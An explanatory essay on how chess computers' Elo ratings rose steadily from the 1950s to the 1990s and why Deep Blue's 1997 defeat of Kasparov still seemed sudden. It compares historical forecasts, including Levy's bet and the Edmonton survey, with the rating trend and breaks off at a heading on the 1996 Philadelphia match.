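# Deep Blue's 1997 victory: sudden to the public, gradual in the ratings

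## How chess strength is measured and what is being compared

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built to play at world championship level. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It was the first machine to beat a reigning champion in a match at tournament pace, and news media around the world reported the result as a shock. The ratings of chess programs show no comparable jump. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies abrupt advances in technology, covers the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. It found no single year with a jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress.

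The Swedish list ranks commercial programs on ordinary computers. Deep Blue, a single special-purpose machine, never appeared on it, so the list cannot be used to determine whether Deep Blue was above the trend. It does show that the field around Deep Blue was improving at a fairly steady pace, even though the victory seemed sudden to the public. How much can be concluded from that contrast depends on what a rating is and how a machine gets one.

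### The Elo scale

Chess federations express playing strength as a number on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo designed around 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), Elo observed that every player has good and bad days. He assumed that a player's performances follow a bell curve around an average that changes slowly. A single game doesn't directly measure performance, so the system infers strength from results against rated opponents.

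At the heart of the system is one rule, which Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, treats as its only axiom: the difference between two players' ratings determines the share of the points that each should take from the other. A win is worth 1 point, a draw one half and a loss nothing. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

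If two players have equal ratings, D is 0. Ten to the power of 0 is 1, so E = 1/2, or 0.50. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76, and the weaker player's expected score is the remaining 0.24. The curve is shaped like a flattened S. A 100-point lead raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.64, but extending a lead from 400 to 500 points raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95.

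An expected score is an average, so different combinations of wins, draws and losses can produce the same score. A player could average 0.76 by winning 76 games in a hundred and losing the rest, or by winning 52 and drawing 48.

Two curves are in common use, the bell curve that Elo worked with and the logistic curve above, which the United States Chess Federation later adopted. The conversion table in FIDE's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) gives 0.76 for a 200-point lead, the same as the formula, and 0.92 for a 400-point lead, compared with 0.91 from the formula. This difference is too small to matter here. Higher-rated players also score slightly less in practice than the curve predicts. According to Regan, players with a 200-point advantage score slightly less than 75 per cent, because the ratings themselves are uncertain.

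After an event, the rating system subtracts a player's expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant called K, and adds the result to the player's old rating. FIDE sets K at 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. If such a player meets ten opponents who are each rated 200 points lower, the expected score is 7.6, and a score of 6 lowers the player's rating by 16 points.

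Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, and it makes no sense to call a player rated 2800 twice as strong as one rated 1400. Elo compared his scale to the Celsius scale, where the size of the unit is a matter of convention. He kept four-digit numbers, and 2000 as the mark of a strong club player, because American players were already used to them.

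The conventional landmarks are nonetheless stable enough to use:

| Rating | Level of play |
|---|---|
| about 800 | adult beginner |
| about 1500 | average tournament player |
| 2200 | master |
| 2400 | international master |
| 2500 | grandmaster |
| about 2800 | Kasparov in 1997 |

The ratings at the bottom of the table are the least certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800, while the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes, puts an adult beginner at 600. The ratings at the top are less disputable. FIDE requires a rating of 2400 for the international master title and 2500 for the grandmaster title, along with qualifying results, and Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800. By the rating formula, he should have scored about 85 per cent of the points against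 an ordinary grandmaster.

The lecture notes also divide the range of playing strength into steps of 200 rating points. When two players are one step apart, the stronger takes about three quarters of the points in their games. The notes count eleven steps from an adult beginner to the world champion. A machine that improves from beginner to champion has to pass through all of them, and its rating history records which step it had reached at each date.

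Comparing chess strength across decades requires a rating scale whose meaning stays the same. Many players have suspected that ratings inflate, so that a 2500 rating represents weaker play in later years than in earlier ones. Regan calls this suspicion unproven and considers the system reasonably reliable for projections. Elo was modest about the system's precision, comparing the rating of players to measuring the position of a cork on rough water with a yardstick hung from a rope in the wind.

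### How a machine gets a rating

The most direct method is to have the machine play rated humans and calculate its performance rating, which is the rating at which its results would be exactly as expected. Elo's formula adds the opponents' average rating to the rating difference that corresponds to the machine's percentage score. For example, a program that scores 6 points in 8 games against opponents who average 2400 has scored 75 per cent. FIDE's table converts that to a difference of 193 points, so the program's performance rating is 2593.

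A performance rating is unreliable when it is based on few games. If the same program had won one of the games it drew, its score would have been 6½ and its performance rating would have risen by 58 points to 2651. A perfect score gives no finite rating, because no rating is high enough to make eight wins out of eight the expected result, so FIDE's table uses a notional difference of 800 points. Elo thought that a reliable rating needed at least thirty games, and the United States federation labels a rating from 25 games or fewer "provisional". Machines seldom played that many. Regan counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in forty years, and at most a dozen for any one major version of a machine. Most of the single ratings that writers give for early chess computers therefore have a wide margin of error, often wider than the difference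 between a master and an international master.

The other method is to have programs play each other. These games are easy to arrange, so testers can collect a large sample. The best-known result is the SSDF list, which the Swedish Chess Computer Association compiled from thousands of games at tournament time limits on standard hardware, with error bars for each program. This method shows whether one commercial program was stronger than another, and by how much, far more reliably than a handful of games against grandmasters.

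But games between programs determine only the gaps between their ratings, not the overall level of a list of this kind, and Regan notes that such games do not connect to the human rating system. Someone has to calibrate the list by other means, usually by having a few of the programs play humans, and the calibration can become inaccurate. The Chessprogramming wiki, an online reference work on chess software, records several occasions on which the Swedish association lowered all its ratings together. It lowered them by about 70 points in 1989, and by 100 in 2000 because the top of the list had drifted too high in comparison with humans.

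Applying such a correction to the whole series does not affect a claim about steady progress, but it matters a good deal for any claim about when programs overtook people. The top rating on the list rose by an average of roughly 54 points a year between 1984 and 2020, so a 100-point error in the anchor moves that date by nearly two years.

Rating gaps between programs may not carry over to human opponents either. A program that differs from another only in seeing the same tactics slightly sooner could beat it heavily, yet do only a little better against a grandmaster who avoids tactical positions. Hardware also matters, since the same program plays better on a faster computer. A program's rating against humans can therefore differ widely from its rating on a list of programs, even if both are calculated correctly.

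Regan has developed a third approach, which doesn't use game results. A strong modern program examines the moves a player chose and estimates the rating of a human who would choose equally well. Each game provides dozens of moves to judge, whereas the Elo system uses only the result, and the same measure applies to humans and machines of any period. Regan concedes that the method measures similarity to the judging program more than the difficulty of the problems a player set the opponent. His margins of error for the machines of the 1980s and 1990s also mostly exceed 200 points in either direction, so the method is more useful for checking the older estimates than for replacing them.

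### Continuity, suddenness and the crossing

"Measured continuity" here means progress without large jumps on a stated scale. The rating record is evidence about continuity on one scale, the rating of the best chess machine. A claim of continuity has to name its scale, because the same machines could show smooth progress in rating points and uneven progress by some other measure.

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, or a jump above a trend, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If the best chess program had been gaining 50 rating points a year and then suddenly rose 200 points above the trend, that would be a four-year discontinuity. The group is mainly interested in jumps of ten years or more. At 50 points a year, a ten-year jump is 500 points at once, the difference between a strong club player and a grandmaster. A record with no jump that large may still contain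 smaller ones that mattered to the people who played the machines.

Felt suddenness is how abrupt an advance seems to people who had not expected it at that time or in that form. It has no unit of measurement, and the evidence for it is what people predicted beforehand and what they wrote and said. It also varies between people. An engineer who had followed the ratings for ten years and a newspaper reader who had never heard of them could watch the same match and disagree about whether anything sudden had happened.

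The crossing, the point at which the best machine becomes stronger than the best human, is distinct from both the rating curve and the public event. A machine's first match win against a champion does not establish that the crossing has happened, because a short match is weak evidence of superior strength. A player rated 50 points below the opponent has an expected score of about 0.43 per game. If half of the games are draws, that player will still win a six-game match about one time in five. AI Impacts therefore does not infer from the 1997 result that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov. It dates the crossing to 2006 by comparing the Swedish list with human ratings, so the problem with the list's anchor also affects that date.

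Some writers on artificial intelligence use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, while others mean the period in which AI begins to transform the economy. Under either definition, a takeoff could be gradual and still affect people abruptly. A champion's defeat in a board game is neither kind of takeoff, but chess is a small and unusually well-measured case for examining how people can experience a gradual rise as sudden.

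### Date, manner and meaning

An event can surprise people by happening at all or by when it happens. Someone who was sure that a machine would one day beat the world champion, but expected it in 2010, would have been surprised in May 1997 only by the date. A rating curve helps with the question of timing because one can extend it to estimate the year in which machines reach the champion's level, within the ratings' margin of error.

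Someone might also have predicted the year correctly and still been surprised by how the machine won. Researchers first took up computer chess partly for insight into the human mind, and Regan describes how it turned into an effort to get the most power out of hardware and software. Anyone who had expected the winning machine to reason like a grandmaster would have found it strange that it won by enormous calculation. No rating could have prepared them for this, since a rating summarises results and contains no information about how the player finds its moves.

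A spectator who had foreseen both the year and the method of Deep Blue's victory could still have been surprised by its meaning or unsure what followed from it. Many people had regarded skill at chess as a mark of general intelligence. On that view, either a machine that beat the champion should have been able to do much else, or the defeat should have changed what people thought about human minds.

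Headlines seldom distinguish among these. A report that the world was stunned is compatible with all of them, and only people's prior expectations can show which one applied. Forecasts that name a year are the best evidence about the date and the easiest to compare with a rating curve. Evidence about manner and meaning has to come from what players, programmers and commentators thought a machine would need to win.

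## 1957 to 1987: steady gains from beginner to master strength

In 1957 or 1958, Alex Bernstein and his colleagues finished the first program that could play a complete game by the full rules of chess. It ran on an IBM 704 mainframe and played like a beginner. By 1983, a machine had earned a master's rating from the United States Chess Federation.

The evidence for the years in between is uneven, and the earliest figure is the least reliable. It comes from a graph in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1998), which shows computer chess ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. The caption gives no source for the 800. Also, 1956 is a little early for Bernstein's program, and earlier programs played only reduced versions of the game, so the figure probably indicates little more than beginner strength.

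Better evidence begins in the mid-1960s. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, wrote in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that MacHack-6, a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached the standard of an average tournament player, about 1500, in 1966. *A Short History of Computer Chess* (Marsland, 1990) is more cautious, calling the program better than most casual players, a weaker group. In the early 1980s, the Minneapolis Star Tribune reported that Cray Blitz, a program for Cray supercomputers, had just won the Mississippi state championship against human players.

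| Date | Program | Rating | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–58 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | Poor: a point on Moravec's graph with no stated source |
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | about 1500 | Fair: a verbal description by Hsu and colleagues, turned into a number |
| 1979 | Northwestern University's programs | past 2000 | Good: a date from Hsu and colleagues for passing expert level |
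| early 1980s | Cray Blitz | about 2200 | Fair: a provisional master's rating, which rests on few games |
| 1983 | Belle, from Bell Laboratories | 2200 | Best: a federation rating that won its builders a $5,000 prize |
| 1985–86 | Hitech and Cray Blitz | above 2200, no firm figure | Weak: mostly results against other programs |

Ratings rose by an average of 38 points a year from MacHack's 1500 in 1966 to 2000 in 1979, then by 50 points a year up to Belle's 2200. The decade before MacHack looks steeper, at about 70 points a year, but that depends on Moravec's rating for the first program. If that program should have been rated 1100, the early gain would fall to 40 points a year. *Computer Chess*, an article published in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's in about 1993, plotted the best programs since 1950 and found a gain of 40 points a year, compared with about 2 points a year for the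 best humans.

These are American ratings. David Levy, a Scottish international master who spent much of his career around chess programs, estimated that American ratings ran about 150 points higher than international ones. By that estimate, Belle's 2200 was equivalent to perhaps 2050 on the international scale, on which Kasparov was rated 2800, so the machines of 1983 were further from the champion than they appear when the ratings are compared without adjustment.

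### Why the line was nearly straight

The strongest programs of the period chose moves by search. They generated every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on to a set depth. They scored the final positions, mainly by counting pieces, and worked backwards, assuming each side would pick its best option. Programmers measure the depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

A typical position offers about 38 legal moves, so each additional ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. A method called alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six, according to Hsu and colleagues, without changing the answer. Once the program has found a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the remaining replies to that move.

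In the 1970s programmers found that ratings rose almost in proportion to depth, by about 200 points for each ply. The value of a faster computer follows from those two numbers. A sixfold increase in speed buys one ply, so a doubling buys a fraction of one:

log 2 / log 6 ≈ 0.39 ply

0.39 × 200 ≈ 77 rating points

At 77 rating points per doubling of computer speed, programs would gain 39 points a year if speed doubled every 24 months, and 52 if it doubled every 18 months. The observed average from 1966 to 1983 was 41. Speed grew exponentially and strength grew with the logarithm of speed, so strength rose linearly over time. Pruning contributed a good deal to the yearly gain. Without it, each extra ply would have required searching 38 times as many positions, and a doubling of speed would have added only about 38 points.

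Recorded speeds roughly fit this. According to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*, not a strong source, the Northwestern program Chess 4.7 examined 3,000 positions a second in 1978. Hitech, a special-purpose machine at Carnegie Mellon University with a chip for each square of the board, examined 120,000 in about 1986. That is a fortyfold increase in eight years, or one doubling every 18 months. It would let the program search two plies deeper, which puts Hitech somewhere near 2400 if Chess 4.7 played at 2000 strength.

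Moravec estimates that the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-millionfold between 1956 and 1997, which is about 23 doublings, or one every 21 months. The rise in rating from 800 to 2700 averages 82 points per doubling, close to the calculated 77. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average attributes the whole rise to speed. Moravec also lists other contributors, including a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

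The diminishing returns from deeper search are another reason to doubt that speed alone produced the steady gains. By the estimates in Dr. Dobb's, an extra ply could add as much as 250 points to a weaker program's rating but only about 100 above master level. At 100 points a ply, doubling a computer's speed adds 39 points, within the 30 to 60 given by later estimates. Ordinary growth in computer speed would then have added only 19 to 26 points a year. For ratings to keep rising at the same rate past 2200, the machines needed either better software or special chips that gained speed faster than general-purpose computers did.

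Levy thought that software mattered most. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he names the annual computer tournaments, which began in New York in 1970, as the main cause of the steady improvement. Programmers talked during the games and went home with one another's ideas. Some of those ideas reduced the computation that search required. Hash tables, for example, store positions the program has already examined, so it needn't analyse them again when a different order of moves leads to them. The surviving figures don't allow a clean division of the gains between hardware and software, but the ply calculation shows that faster hardware could account for most of the rise in ratings up to master level, even with no new insight into chess.

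### From "within ten years" to "never"

In the early years, many researchers expected progress to come from insight. Hsu and colleagues divide the field into an emulation camp, which wanted computers to reason about moves as people do, and an engineering camp, which didn't mind how the machine found its moves. The emulation camp had the most influence at first.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, worked with Cliff Shaw on a program intended to imitate the way grandmasters play. It needed more than an hour for each move. Simon and Newell also made the field's best-known forecast, that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Accounts date the forecast to 1957 or 1958. By Moravec's figures, it required a rise of about 1,900 rating points in a decade, or 190 a year, and the machines went on to improve at about a quarter of that rate. Simon and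 Newell had no record of past progress to go by, since the first full chess program had only just appeared and Elo had not yet designed his rating scale.

The Dr. Dobb's article recounts its writer's conversation with Simon about the prediction in the 1960s. Simon seemed embarrassed but defended it, because he had assumed that many more people would work on the problem. By his account, the forecast was for ten years of serious effort, which had not taken place. This is a fair point about research, but it means that the passing of time alone could never prove the prediction wrong. Some philosophers instead took the missed deadline as evidence that computers could not beat the best humans even in principle. The ratings supported neither side. Ten years after the forecast, the best program had climbed from beginner to roughly average tournament strength.

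John McCarthy, another founder of the field, made the next ten-year prediction in August 1968. After losing a friendly game to Levy, then the Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh, he said that a program would be able to beat Levy within that time. Levy offered to bet £500 against it, more than half his annual salary of £895. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) records that their host, Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, immediately took half of McCarthy's side. Seymour Papert of MIT joined about a year later and said he would have been happy with five years. Another programmer's stake and an increase from Michie brought the total to £1,250.

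Based on the rating trend, Levy could have expected to win his bet. He put his own strength at about 2510 on the American scale. A program that started at 1500 in 1966 and gained 40 points a year would have reached 1980 when the bet expired in 1978, about 500 points below him. It would have reached 2510 in 1991, and Deep Thought actually beat him in 1989.

In 1973 Levy went further than his bet, writing that no program would become an international master before the end of the century and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". He cited the lack of conceptual progress in more than twenty years of work. That was a reasonable description of the field's ideas, but the programs' ratings had still been rising.

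For most of the decade, the programs' improvement made little practical difference to Levy. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as writing that until 1977 there seemed no point in a formal challenge match, because no program was good enough. Then the Northwestern programs began to do well against people. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) described the change in mood. Levy, who would win his bet a year later, joked that he would "need odds the next time". Monty Newborn, who organised the annual tournaments, recalled that strong players had come to laugh seven years earlier and now came to watch.

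Levy played the deciding match against Chess 4.7 in Toronto in August and September 1978. He planned to check each position for tactical tricks within the program's range of three, five or seven moves, and otherwise make quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for its search to find. Each extra ply a program searched made this plan harder for a human opponent to carry out. Levy nearly lost the first game before drawing it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried a sharp, unsound opening as an experiment, and the program beat him. He returned to his original plan in the fifth and won.

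In his Computer History Museum interview, Levy says he won 3½–1½ and that the last game was not played because he had already won the match. His game-by-game description adds up to that score. Some accounts give 4½–1½, which would require a sixth game. The result is a poor guide to the program's rating because the match had only five games, one of them an experiment. The program's 30 per cent score against a player rated about 2365 internationally gives a performance rating near 2215, but Levy agreed with his interviewer that its true strength was approximately 2000, perhaps more.

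McCarthy paid the bet cheerfully. He wrote to Levy that he had expected an intelligent program to win it for him, and that he was sorry all the real progress had come from brute force, which meant examining enormous numbers of positions with little understanding of any of them.

Levy, the winner, later changed his mind. The blog Afflictor, in *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, reprints part of a 1979 interview in which he told the magazine *Omni* that a "terrifyingly good world champion" was certain to come. Six years earlier, he had dismissed the idea of a computer world champion as fiction. The best programs had probably gained 200 to 300 rating points between the two statements. Levy also expected computers to become a hundred thousand or even a million times faster within a decade. At the rates used above, ten years of growth gives a factor of 32 to 100, so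 his estimate was far too high, even allowing for the many parallel machines he also had in mind.

People who built the programs disagreed just as widely. The January 1982 issue of *Softline*, a home-computer magazine, printed a set of guesses that later writers often repeat, made at a tournament held no later than 1981. On the last evening, Newborn said that a program might be world champion within five years. Michael Valvo, an international master, said ten, and Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, said fifteen. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's builders, expected it to take more than twenty, and a few people said it would never happen. The most common guess was around the year 2000. The Spracklens' guess points to 1996, and the most common guess missed the 1997 match by about three years, so the middle of the range was quite accurate. Newspaper readers could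 have seen a similar but vaguer forecast in the Star Tribune, which reported that many experts expected a computer champion in "10 years or 20 or 30 or longer".

In 1984 the Association for Computing Machinery put the question to a panel at its conference in San Francisco. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes the experts as unable to agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human. According to Marsland, who sat on the panel, Newborn again said five years. Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt, who had each built a leading program, said about the end of the century. Thompson called it inevitable but gave no date. Marsland answered "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". Four of the five expected it to happen, so the disagreement was mainly over when.

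None of the answers Marsland reports includes a rating or a rate of gain. A few ratings existed by then, but the straight-line trend is much easier to see on graphs from the 1990s. A straight line through the ratings of MacHack in 1966 and Belle in 1983 reaches 2500 on the American scale in about 1990. For Newborn's answer of five years to be right, ratings had to rise more than twice as fast. For "never" to be right, they had to level off, and there was no sign of that. In 1986 Levy, who had by then been a skeptic and then a convert, extrapolated from the ratings to predict a date.

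## 1988 to 1996: grandmaster strength, forecasts and the first match

Levy plotted the performance ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line to the world champion's level, which it reached in 1994. The forecast appears in *How Computers Play Chess*, which he and Newborn published in 1991. A reader, Jay Whitley, summarised it in a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993). The forecast was three years early, as Deep Blue won its match in 1997.

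The forecast date depended heavily on the assumed rate of improvement and the target rating. Starting from Belle's 2200 in 1983, a gain of 40 points a year reaches 2800 in 1998, and a gain of 50 does so in 1995. Levy's 150-point correction for American ratings puts a 2800 champion at 2950 on the American scale, which moves those dates to about 2002 and 1998. Kasparov had not yet reached 2800 in 1986, so a lower target may explain why Levy's date was earlier than any of these. A straight-line projection could therefore support any year from the early 1990s to about 2002.

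### Deep Thought

Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought, the first machine to play at grandmaster level, without an official sponsor. One of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had designed a single chip that generated chess moves ten times as fast as Hitech's 64 chips. He then built the machine with Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk, and by August 1988 it was searching 750,000 positions a second.

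The program searched further ahead where it found only one good reply to a move, because a series of forced moves can decide a game beyond the normal depth of the search. The team also had the program tune its own scoring of positions by comparing its preferred moves with those that masters had chosen in 900 games.

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and offered advice to any grandmaster who had difficulties with computers. Ten months later, as Hsu and colleagues recount, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster and former contender for the world title, at a tournament in Long Beach, California. Deep Thought scored 6½ points out of 8 and tied for first place with grandmaster Tony Miles.

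Based on the rating trend, chess computers were due to reach grandmaster strength in about 1990. By the summer of that year, the United States Chess Federation had rated Deep Thought at 2552, about 40 points above the trend line.

The results behind that rating don't agree very well. Deep Thought had scored 50 per cent in 10 tournament games against grandmasters, which suggests a strength of a little over 2500. It had also scored 86 per cent in 14 games against international masters, which is the expected score for a player rated about 310 points above them, or roughly 2700 if they averaged 2400. But Levy's 150-point correction lowers 2552 to about 2400 on the international scale, the standard of an international master. Hsu and colleagues placed the machine in the bottom half of the grandmaster range, and it would be hard to be more exact with so few games.

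Chess players could find reasons to discount Larsen's defeat. He was past his best, although The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ `Mates Computer* ranked him 96th in the world and Rocks, in *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a column in a New Zealand newspaper, put him in the top 50. Rocks thought that Larsen had become impatient and tried to beat the machine at tactics, where it was strongest. He also argued that tactics decide fewer games at higher levels, so a machine could improve only so much through better tactics.

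Rocks was responding to Hans Berliner, the creator of Hitech, who had predicted that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Rocks noted that computer chess programmers had a record of wild optimism, but that chess writers who answered "never" had also been wrong.

### Kasparov's answer

Kasparov played Deep Thought in New York in October 1989 and won both games. He faced an experimental six-processor version that searched more than two million positions a second. He played quietly in the first game, but in the second he attacked from the opening and won the machine's queen on move 18. Campbell suspected a bug because the program "wasn't looking at the right moves", the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer--Twice*.

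Deep Thought would probably have lost even if it had been working properly. Its recent performance rating was about 2600, and a comparison by Hsu and colleagues a year later implies a peak rating of about 2900 for Kasparov, presumably on the American scale. A player rated 300 points higher should score about 1.7 out of 2, so Kasparov's 2–0 win was close to the expected result.

By November 1989 Kasparov had given up his claim that ordinary grandmasters were safe from computers until 2000, and made that claim only for the world champion. In a French magazine interview earlier that year, which Winter translates in *Chess and Computers*, he declared, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He said no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination, and asked the interviewer to imagine a machine writing a novel. After the New York match, however, he predicted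 that machines would beat strong grandmasters within two or three years. In November he told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that he did not think a computer would beat the world's best player before the end of the century.

According to a report of his visit to Harvard that autumn, he also planned to take the time to find a way of dealing with computers when they became strong enough to worry him. The report appears in Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015), a blog post that collects newsgroup messages from the period.

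Kasparov accepted that machines could calculate, but he was confident because he thought chess also needed fantasy and intuition, which they lacked. Winter, a chess historian, wrote in 1989, however, that machines might never learn long-term planning but might become so good at analysing variations that this weakness would hardly matter.

### A machine a thousand times faster

IBM hired Hsu, Anantharaman and Campbell to build a successor. In their *Scientific American* article of October 1990, Hsu and colleagues described a machine with 1,000 chess chips that would examine a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. They projected its rating from the 1970s rule of one ply, or 200 points, for each sixfold increase in speed:

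log 1000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9 plies

3.9 × 200 ≈ 770 rating points

The article puts the gain at about 800 points, which would give the machine a rating of 3400, 500 above Kasparov's record. The team thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger and other improvements would let it win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied in a private message that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.

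The projection assumed that each extra ply still added 200 points above master level, where other estimates were nearer 100. At 100 points a ply, the billion-position machine would gain about 390 points and reach roughly 3000, still above Kasparov but by less than 100 points.

The choice between those figures also changes how fast a machine had to be just to match him. At 200 points a ply, making up 300 points meant searching 1.5 plies deeper than Deep Thought, which takes about 11 million positions a second. At 100 points a ply, it meant searching three plies deeper, which takes about 160 million.

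Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, doubted that speed would be enough. In a conference panel, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), he predicted that existing methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to set up a position that a computer would not understand at all, even if it were 1,000 times as fast.

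Only a year earlier, he and Marsland had edited a book on computer chess. In its preface, Thompson (1990), who co-built Belle, wrote that the defeat of the world champion was "in sight", and the editors agreed that it might take only a few years.

Marsland, who had been more doubtful in 1984, was also on the 1991 panel. He expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within twenty-five.

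### The forecasts against the result

The largest set of forecasts comes from the world computer chess championship in Edmonton in May 1989, six months after Larsen's defeat. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Deep Thought won all five of its games there. Levy and Newborn's book lists when 43 computer scientists and strong players at the event expected a program to be able to defeat the human champion. The mean of the answers that named a year was 2005. Whitley judged the median, or middle answer, to be about 2000. The median is the better summary because a few very late dates can raise a mean, and a mean can't include answers of "never".

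Levy's own answer was 2014, twenty years later than the date his graph indicated. In his chapter of the 1990 book, he argued that programs would need a new kind of chess knowledge to beat Kasparov, which the editors thought would be hard to achieve. His argument may explain why he set the trend aside. In December 1989, seven months after the survey, Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0. According to Marsland and Schaeffer, the score was more decisive than most people in the field had imagined.

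Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in Edmonton. When Whitley asked in March 1993 whether he had changed his mind, he said he now expected it to happen between 2010 and 2020. He had been puzzling over isolated passed pawns for a couple of years. Such a pawn has no enemy pawns able to stop it and no friendly pawns beside it to protect it. It can win the game, or it can tie down the pieces defending it and then fall. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not, because the outcome lay too many moves ahead for it to search. Two weeks earlier, the program had created such a pawn, become tied up defending it and been lucky to draw. He thought deeper search and general rules would take machines past masters, but not past Kasparov or Karpov if those two could survive the tactics.

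In the same discussion, Hyatt put Kasparov no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best machines. Gaining 40 to 50 points a year, the machines would close that gap in four to eight years, between 1997 and 2001. His estimate of the gap implied a date at least nine years earlier than his forecast. He knew in detail what his program couldn't do, and seems to have given that more weight than the rate at which ratings were rising.

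Some forecasters also remained optimistic after Kasparov's win in New York. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which ran the annual American computer chess tournaments, expected a computer to be world champion within four years.

| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted year | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, extending the rating graph | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
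| Berliner | 1989 | by 1992 | 5 years early |
| Hsu, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman, a chess master, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Median of the Edmonton survey | 1989 | about 2000 | about 3 years late |
| Hyatt, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean of the Edmonton survey, finite answers | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
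| David Cahlander, Edmonton survey | 1989 | never | no finite error |
| Kasparov | 1989 | 2000 or later | at least 3 years late |
| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Marsland | 1991 | by 2016 | correct, with 19 years to spare |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Levy's extrapolation and the Edmonton median each missed by about three years, in opposite directions, which is a good result for forecasts made eleven and eight years ahead. Hsu and Hyatt had both built leading programs, yet by 1993 their predicted dates were about twenty years apart, so knowing the machines well did not guarantee a better forecast. After the 1997 match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of these predictions and compared them with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and one from the yearly gain in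 strength.

The errors in the table also depend on which event the forecasters meant. Whitley took the Edmonton question to be about when a computer would be demonstrably superior to the champion. Hyatt, who had answered it, said it meant winning a match for the title, if such a match were possible. If the test is superiority, and AI Impacts is right to date that to 2006, the survey mean was one year off and Levy's graph was twelve years early.

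Several of Whitley's readers gave separate forecasts for a single game and for a match. Don Wedding guessed 1996 for a game, which was right, and 2020 for a match. Paul Rubin also guessed 1996 for a game but thought there would never be a match, since no champion would agree to one once the machines were obviously getting stronger. Steven Edwards had bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 before the end of 1990. Hitech did so about a year before the deadline, and instead of collecting, he bet double or nothing that a computer would reach world champion status by the end of 1995. He lost the second bet when that deadline passed, less than a year and a half before Deep Blue's match victory.

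### A late machine and fast games

IBM's team planned to have 1,000 chips by 1992 but missed that date. *The Last Human Champion?*, Chabris's detailed account of the project and the 1996 match, describes the plan as too ambitious for three people. In the meantime the team built Deep Thought II, which used up to 24 chips and searched 3 to 5 million positions a second. In 1993 it beat Judit Polgar, the world's leading woman player, in an informal match. But the chess world was growing impatient, and IBM came close to cancelling the project more than once. In May 1995 the machine lost to a PC program at the world computer championship in Hong Kong, where the PC program Fritz won the title.

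By then commercial programs were beating champions under special conditions. Albillo (1997) notes in *How computers play chess*, a review of Levy and Newborn's book, that one of them, Mephisto, had beaten Karpov in a simultaneous exhibition. In 1994 Kasparov lost games of speed chess to computer programs. These losses did not show that a machine could beat the champion in a slow game, where he could think for several minutes about a move. Karpov was playing several opponents at once, and a human in a speed game has little time to check for tactical mistakes, which a computer seldom makes.

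### Philadelphia, February 1996

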